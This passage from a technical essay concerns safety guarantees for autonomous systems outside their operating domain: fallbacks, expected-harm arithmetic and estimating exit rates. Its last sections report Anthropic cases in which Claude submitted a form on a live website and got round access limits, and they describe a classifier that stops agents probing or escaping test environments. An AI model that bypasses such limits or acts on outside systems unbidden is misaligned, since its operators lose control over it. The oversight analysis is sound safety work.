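Here δ is the share of failures that the designers are willing to miss, and *N* is the number of recorded failures. *D* measures how far the failures in service differ from the recorded ones, from 0 if they follow the same pattern to 1 if they have nothing in common. With δ = 0.05 and 99 recorded failures, the aircraft has at least a 94 per cent chance of staying safe if *D* is 0. If *D* is 0.1, this minimum drops to 84 per cent.

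This covers weather in which the original controller had no guarantee. It is also partly independent of the cause of failure, because *D* compares only the aircraft's state, the network's estimate and the detector's score at the moment of failure. A dust storm that produced the same pattern of errors and scores as rain would leave *D* at 0.

But Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can put a tight limit on *D* without further assumptions. An unlisted condition could produce errors unlike any on record, and if *D* is close to 1 the formula guarantees nothing. Stricter guarantees also require more recorded failures, about 100 to tolerate one missed failure in 100 and about a million to tolerate one in a million. The method would not restore the shuttle's figure of one in a million. It suits a company that takes a system trained on American runways to Europe and can make some supervised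 trial runs there first. It needs far less data than retraining the network.

### What has to be true for a fallback to help

Even without any guarantee, a fallback may reduce the number of injuries. The case for expecting this has five premises:

1. Something on board notices in time that the system has left its domain.
2. A safe state exists, and the system can reach it.
3. The fallback's own assumptions hold outside the domain.
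4. Whatever defeated the main system does not also defeat the fallback.
5. The fallback does little harm when it starts needlessly.

The shuttle may leave its operating domain without any sign, as it does on the clear film of diesel. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a possible reply, that a car can ignore the circumstances and detect only an imminent collision, since it has few emergency responses, essentially braking and swerving. This is a good reply for an unfamiliar object on a dry road, where the brakes still work, but on the diesel the last second is too late to start braking. The evidence for such systems is also mixed. In tests by the American Automobile Association, automatic emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did not prevent side-on collisions at junctions. A last-second detector therefore protects against some exits without any list of causes,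 but for the rest the shuttle needs a defence that is always on, such as a longer stopping margin.

Sinha and colleagues criticise earlier work for assuming that a fallback, such as handing over to a person, would always be safe. A delivery drone that loses its vision and simply lands, for example, might come down on a busy road. Their planner avoids this by always keeping a "recovery set" within reach, which is a group of states in which the system stays safe without the failed sensor. A drone standing in a field is in such a state because it cannot hit anything in the air. In a simulation where the drone had to cross a road, it kept a landing place on the near side within reach, slowed down, and committed to crossing only when it could reach the far side. A version that looked for a landing place only after its vision had failed crashed onto the road.

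The drone is slower in normal flight as a result, and somebody still has to decide which ground is safe to land on. If a school holds a sports day in the field, landing there is dangerous. Even so, surveying landing places is easier than listing everything that might blind a camera.

The fallback also depends on its own conditions. The drone's landing plan assumes that its remaining sensors, which measure tilt and speed, are always accurate and that the wind stays within known limits. A condition that nobody listed may break these assumptions too. For example, an ice storm that covers the camera is likely to bring strong wind. Still, the fallback needs less than the main system, because the drone has to know its exact position to deliver a parcel but not to land on open ground.

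A common cause may defeat both the main system and its fallback. This is a serious objection to any guarantee based on multiplying their failure rates. It is less serious if the aim is only to lower the expected harm, because a fallback that fails in half of the conditions that defeat the main system still helps in the other half.

Starting a backup needlessly can be dangerous as well as annoying. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a car that correctly identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. Its simple backup detects only an obstruction and brakes as hard as possible, and the driver behind may not be able to stop in time. The danger depends on how often this happens and how violent the response is. Sinha and colleagues point out that a detector could meet their safety condition by starting the fallback every time, but then the aircraft would never reach its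 destination.

### The expected harm

The trade-offs between these premises are easier to judge with numbers. For a single trip,

expected harm = (1 − *p*)*e* + *p*[(1 − *d*)*h* + *df*] + harm from false starts

- *p* is the chance that the trip goes outside the domain.
- *e* is the proved limit on the chance of an injury inside the domain.
- *d* is the chance that the trigger detects an exit in time.
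- *h* is the chance of an injury outside the domain if the fallback does not start.
- *f* is the chance of an injury outside the domain if it does start.

Nobody has measured these for a real shuttle, so these values are illustrative. Suppose one trip in 1,000 goes outside the domain (*p* = 0.001) and one in ten of those would end in an injury without a fallback (*h* = 0.1). The trigger detects 90 per cent of exits (*d* = 0.9), and the fallback reduces the chance of an injury to one in 100 (*f* = 0.01). The proved limit *e* is one in a million.

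About 1,000 of every million trips go outside the domain. Without a fallback, 100 of them end in an injury. With the fallback, the trigger misses 100 exits, which lead to 10 injuries, and the fallback starts in the other 900, which lead to 9. The fallback therefore reduces injuries from 100 to 19, or from 10⁻⁴ to 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ per trip, which is still 19 times the proved limit for trips inside the domain.

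| Exits detected in time | Chance of injury when the fallback starts | Injuries outside the domain, per million trips |
|---|---|---|
| No fallback | – | 100 |
| 50% | 1 in 100 | 55 |
| 90% | 1 in 100 | 19 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 11 |
| 50% | 1 in 10 | 100 |

In the last row, the defence has no benefit because stopping is as dangerous as driving on (*f* = *h*), so better detection would not help either. If stopping is more dangerous than driving on, better detection makes injuries more likely. For injuries outside the domain to match the limit of one in a million, the trigger would have to detect about 99.5 per cent of exits and the fallback would have to reduce the chance of an injury to 1 in 2,000.

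Improving the fallback would reduce injuries far more than strengthening the proof. If the engineers made their proof ten times stronger, so that the limit inside the domain fell to one in ten million, the total would drop from 20 injuries per million trips to about 19.

Because the formula uses averages, it can underestimate injuries when the exits the trigger misses are more dangerous than those it detects. Suppose the trigger still detects 900 of 1,000 exits, but these are mostly mild, with a 2 per cent chance of injury each, while the 100 it misses are severe, with an 82 per cent chance. Without a fallback there would still be 100 injuries, 18 from the detected exits and 82 from the missed ones. The fallback reduces the 18 to 9 but does nothing about the 82, so 91 people are hurt instead of the 19 calculated from averages. This pattern is plausible because an easily detected hazard, such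 as heavy snow, also makes other road users slow down, while a hidden one does not. The opposite is possible too, since a fire is both obvious and very dangerous. Engineers can check past incidents to see which pattern is more common, but only for kinds of incident that have already happened.

Needless stops add little risk in this example. If the shuttle stops needlessly on one trip in 100, and each stop has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing an injury, these stops cause half an injury per million trips, while the fallback prevents 81. But if only one trip in a million went outside the domain, the fallback would prevent less than a tenth of an injury per million trips and would do more harm than good. With these figures, the fallback prevents more injuries than it causes if more than about one trip in 160,000 goes outside the domain.

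Engineers therefore need only a rough estimate of *p* to decide whether to fit a fallback, but a much more accurate one to tell the regulator how safe the shuttle is overall.

### Whether anyone can know how often a system leaves its domain

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same reasoning to scientific reports on unlikely catastrophes, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. A report may put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but that figure holds only if its argument is sound. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

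One objection is that an unknown flaw could equally mean the report overstates the danger. Ord and colleagues reply that when the stated probability is extremely low, almost any other value would be higher. The same is true of a proved limit of one in a million.

As evidence of how often arguments are flawed, they also cite a statistical study, which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They divide an argument into its background theory, its model of the particular case, and its calculations, each of which can be wrong. If the chance of error is 1 in 10,000 for the theory and 1 in 1,000 each for the model and the calculations, the argument has a flaw about 21 times in 10,000. A computer-checked proof removes nearly all the calculation errors, but the chance of a flaw is still about 11 in 10,000,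 mostly from the model.

These error rates, though, estimate the chance that an argument has a flaw, so they do not give a value for *p*, the chance that a particular trip runs into one. A list of road conditions is almost certain to be incomplete, but the missing conditions may be so rare that the shuttle hardly ever meets them.

The (1 − ε)ⁿ estimate from Dalrymple and colleagues, where ε is the highest chance that the world model is wrong at any one step, comes closer to what the regulator needs. It treats every error as harmful, which is appropriate for a guarantee because nobody has proved anything about what happens when the model is wrong. But Dalrymple and colleagues suppose that "we have reason to believe" a certain value of ε, and the formula doesn't provide that reason because ε is one of its inputs.

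The result also depends on how errors are spread over time. With ε at one in a million and ten steps a second, the formula gives a 3.5 per cent chance of at least one error in an hour. If a typical error lasts 100 steps, as it might while the shuttle crosses a long spill, the same error rate means a hundredth as many separate errors, and the chance of meeting one in an hour falls to about 0.036 per cent.

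A harder problem is that ε may depend on what the system decides to do. In their survey of learned world models, Wang and colleagues warn that a planner can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose the model is wrong about one route in 1,000, and each error makes a route look better than any correctly modelled one. A shuttle that chose routes at random would pick a wrongly modelled route on one trip in 1,000. A planner that takes the best-looking of 100 routes will pick a wrongly modelled one whenever the 100 include one. This happens on about 9.5 per cent of trips, 95 times as often as with random choice, even though the model's error rate is the same.

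Engineers could instead estimate *p* from experience. After *n* hours without an exit, they can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3/*n* per hour, because a higher rate would have given less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. If each trip takes an hour, 3,000 hours without an exit support the assumption that *p* is below 0.001.

This works well for listed conditions such as snow, where an instrument records each exit. With unlisted conditions, a trip counts as free of exits if nobody noticed one. The shuttle may have driven over diesel a dozen times without having to brake. If staff notice one exit in ten, the upper limit becomes 30/*n*, but for unlisted conditions they cannot tell whether they notice one in ten or one in 10,000. They can avoid this problem by counting injuries, which are hard to overlook. But showing that the shuttle injures people on fewer than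 one trip in a million would take about 3 million trips without an injury, as many as it would take without the proof.

Bloomfield and Rushby explain how earlier evidence can reduce the amount of testing needed. Without any other information, *n* hours without a failure give only about an even chance of another *n* hours without one. But if engineers are already 95 per cent confident that a system contains no faults, they can expect about another 10*n* failure-free hours. This helps with conventional software but is of little use for the operating domain, because nobody should be 95 per cent confident that a list of everything that might matter on a city street is complete.

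Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a statistical method for a similar problem during their wartime codebreaking. They estimated the chance that the next observation would be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. Suppose the shuttle's staff record every unlisted condition they meet in 10,000 trips and find 12 kinds, five of which appeared only once. The chance that the next trip brings a new kind is then about 5 in 10,000. This is probably the best use of an incident log, since it uses known conditions to estimate how often new ones will appear. But the estimate leaves out conditions that nobody noticed, and it assumes that tomorrow's streets will resemble those on which the staff collected the log.

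Finally, a system can cause its own exits from its operating domain. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a football coach who promises the team's owners a win as long as no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring a player near the end of the match. Similarly, a program built only to satisfy "if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold" may do so by making an assumption false. They give the example of a program that must answer every request, on the assumption that nobody repeats a request before receiving an answer and that requests never stop coming. If the program never answers, the assumptions cannot both hold. Past records of how often the surroundings violated the assumptions would not reveal this risk.

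### Fallbacks for the fallback

Each fallback has its own operating domain, so a critic can ask what protects the system when it leaves that domain too. Each further fallback raises the same question. Ord and colleagues describe the same problem with arguments, saying that no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is itself flawed, since that would take another argument.

They reply that the uncertainty can shrink even though it never disappears. If a second argument is independent of the first, the chance that both are flawed is smaller than the chance that one is. Suppose the main system's assumptions fail on one trip in 1,000, a backup's assumptions fail on a tenth of those trips, and a second backup's fail on a tenth of the trips where the first two have failed. All three then fail on one trip in 100,000. Engineers can stop adding layers when the remaining harm is small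 enough to accept. If the second backup shares a weakness with the first and fails on half of the trips where the first two have failed, all three fail on one trip in 20,000, so the extra layer helps much less.

A fallback is sure to work wherever the main system does only if it adds no assumptions of its own. Needing fewer assumptions, as fallbacks are usually said to do, is not quite enough. A fallback controller that assumes braking of at least 2 metres per second squared works on every road where a main controller that assumes 6 would work, and on many others. A fallback that pulls over to the kerb needs less grip because it drives more slowly, but it also needs an empty space at the kerb, which the main system did not. A portable generator doesn't need the building's wiring to the emergency generators, but it does need clean air outdoors. Both of these fallbacks can fail in places where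 the main system would work. Engineers can find such extra assumptions before any accident by listing the assumptions of both systems and marking those that only the fallback needs.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest dividing driving into small domains, which they call micro-ODDs, and giving each its own simple backup. For example, radar could start emergency braking in dense traffic, while cameras that look further ahead could control the speed on a motorway. Backups that suit the road should make fewer unnecessary interventions and respond less abruptly. But another component has to recognise which domain the car is in and choose the right backup. They think this task is simple enough for engineers to verify, and that seems right for the examples they give. On a road outside all of these domains, the component will have no suitable backup to choose unless somebody has provided a default.

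Even a fully verified last guard rests on assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. The top rank uses no world model at all, and engineers instead prove that the system meets its specification in every possible world. Such a proof would remove the need for another guard, because it would hold under all conditions. But only specifications about a program's own output can be proved this way, so the approach does not help with a shuttle that must never hit anyone.

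The regress is therefore a sound objection to the claim that another defence restores the guarantee, but a weak objection to adding one as a fallback. Because of the regress, the last layer should rest on assumptions that somebody can check directly, such as that a barrier is standing or a valve is shut.

### Safe states for general AI agents

The shuttle can at least stop, but it is harder to say what a safe state would be for an AI agent that uses a computer to carry out many kinds of task. Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers can work out the hazards of a system with a specific function from that function and the place where it operates. For a general-purpose system, engineers would have to consider every function people might ask it to perform and every environment where they might use it. A car's core specification can begin with not hitting people, but there is no equally short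 one for an agent that both answers email and rewrites a company's accounting software.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which its AI model, Claude, had acted on real outside systems in ways it should not have, including submitting a form on a live website and getting round limits on what it could reach. Anthropic reported that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. In several of them, the agent itself got past the restriction, so the chance of leaving the operating domain depended partly on the agent. A more capable agent may find more ways round a limit, in which case a low rate of leaving the domain in an earlier model would be poor evidence about a later one.

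According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has also built a classifier that checks in real time whether a model is trying aggressively to probe or escape its test environment, or has unexpectedly gained access to the internet. If so, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The check for internet access concerns the agent's state, so it can apply largely regardless of cause, whether the access came from a wrong setting, a software flaw or the agent's own efforts. This matters because a review of recent tests found several wrong settings that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems.

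Blocking an agent's action before it runs works much like braking before an obstacle. Stopping a car ends most of the danger it posed, apart from the risk of somebody running into it, but stopping an agent after it has submitted a form does not withdraw the form, and the people who received it may already be acting on it. In the harm formula, the fallback is then no better than doing nothing (*f* = *h*), however reliably the trigger detects the mistake.

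Stopping halfway can be worse than either finishing or never starting. For example, an agent moving a company's customer records to a new database might copy the records, switch the website over and then delete the old database. Stopping after the copy does no harm. If the agent stops when only half the web pages use the new database, customers may lose orders, and once the old database is deleted, the move is hard to undo. An agent may also have started other programs, scheduled tasks or given instructions to other agents, and these can continue after it stops.

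The idea of a recovery set suggests that designers can arrange the work so that the agent can always reach a harmless stopping point, and leave irreversible steps until the end. Many databases already do this by grouping changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. The company could keep the old records for a month and require a person to approve the deletion. This works as long as the agent acts on systems that its operator controls. It does not work for an email to a stranger or a payment to another company, which the operator cannot reverse alone.

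The time-limited permission that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend would suit agents too. They also suggest using proofs early on for computer chips, to show that a chip can run only for a limited time or in a limited place, or that people can slow it down or switch it off remotely. Engineers could prove such properties without a model of everything the agent might do. An expiring permission also protects against an agent that has stopped reporting, for whatever reason. But it may expire in the middle of a task, so the harmless stopping places become more important.

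Operators can also limit what the agent can reach. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after its findings in October. This protects outside websites without anyone having to predict what a model might do to them, and because the block lies outside the model, it does not depend on the model's judgement. It does assume that the block has no holes, but staff can test for them. Without live access, the evaluations are less realistic and may miss behaviour that appears only on the real web. A company can accept that for its own tests, but a customer who asks an agent to book a flight needs it to reach the airline's website.
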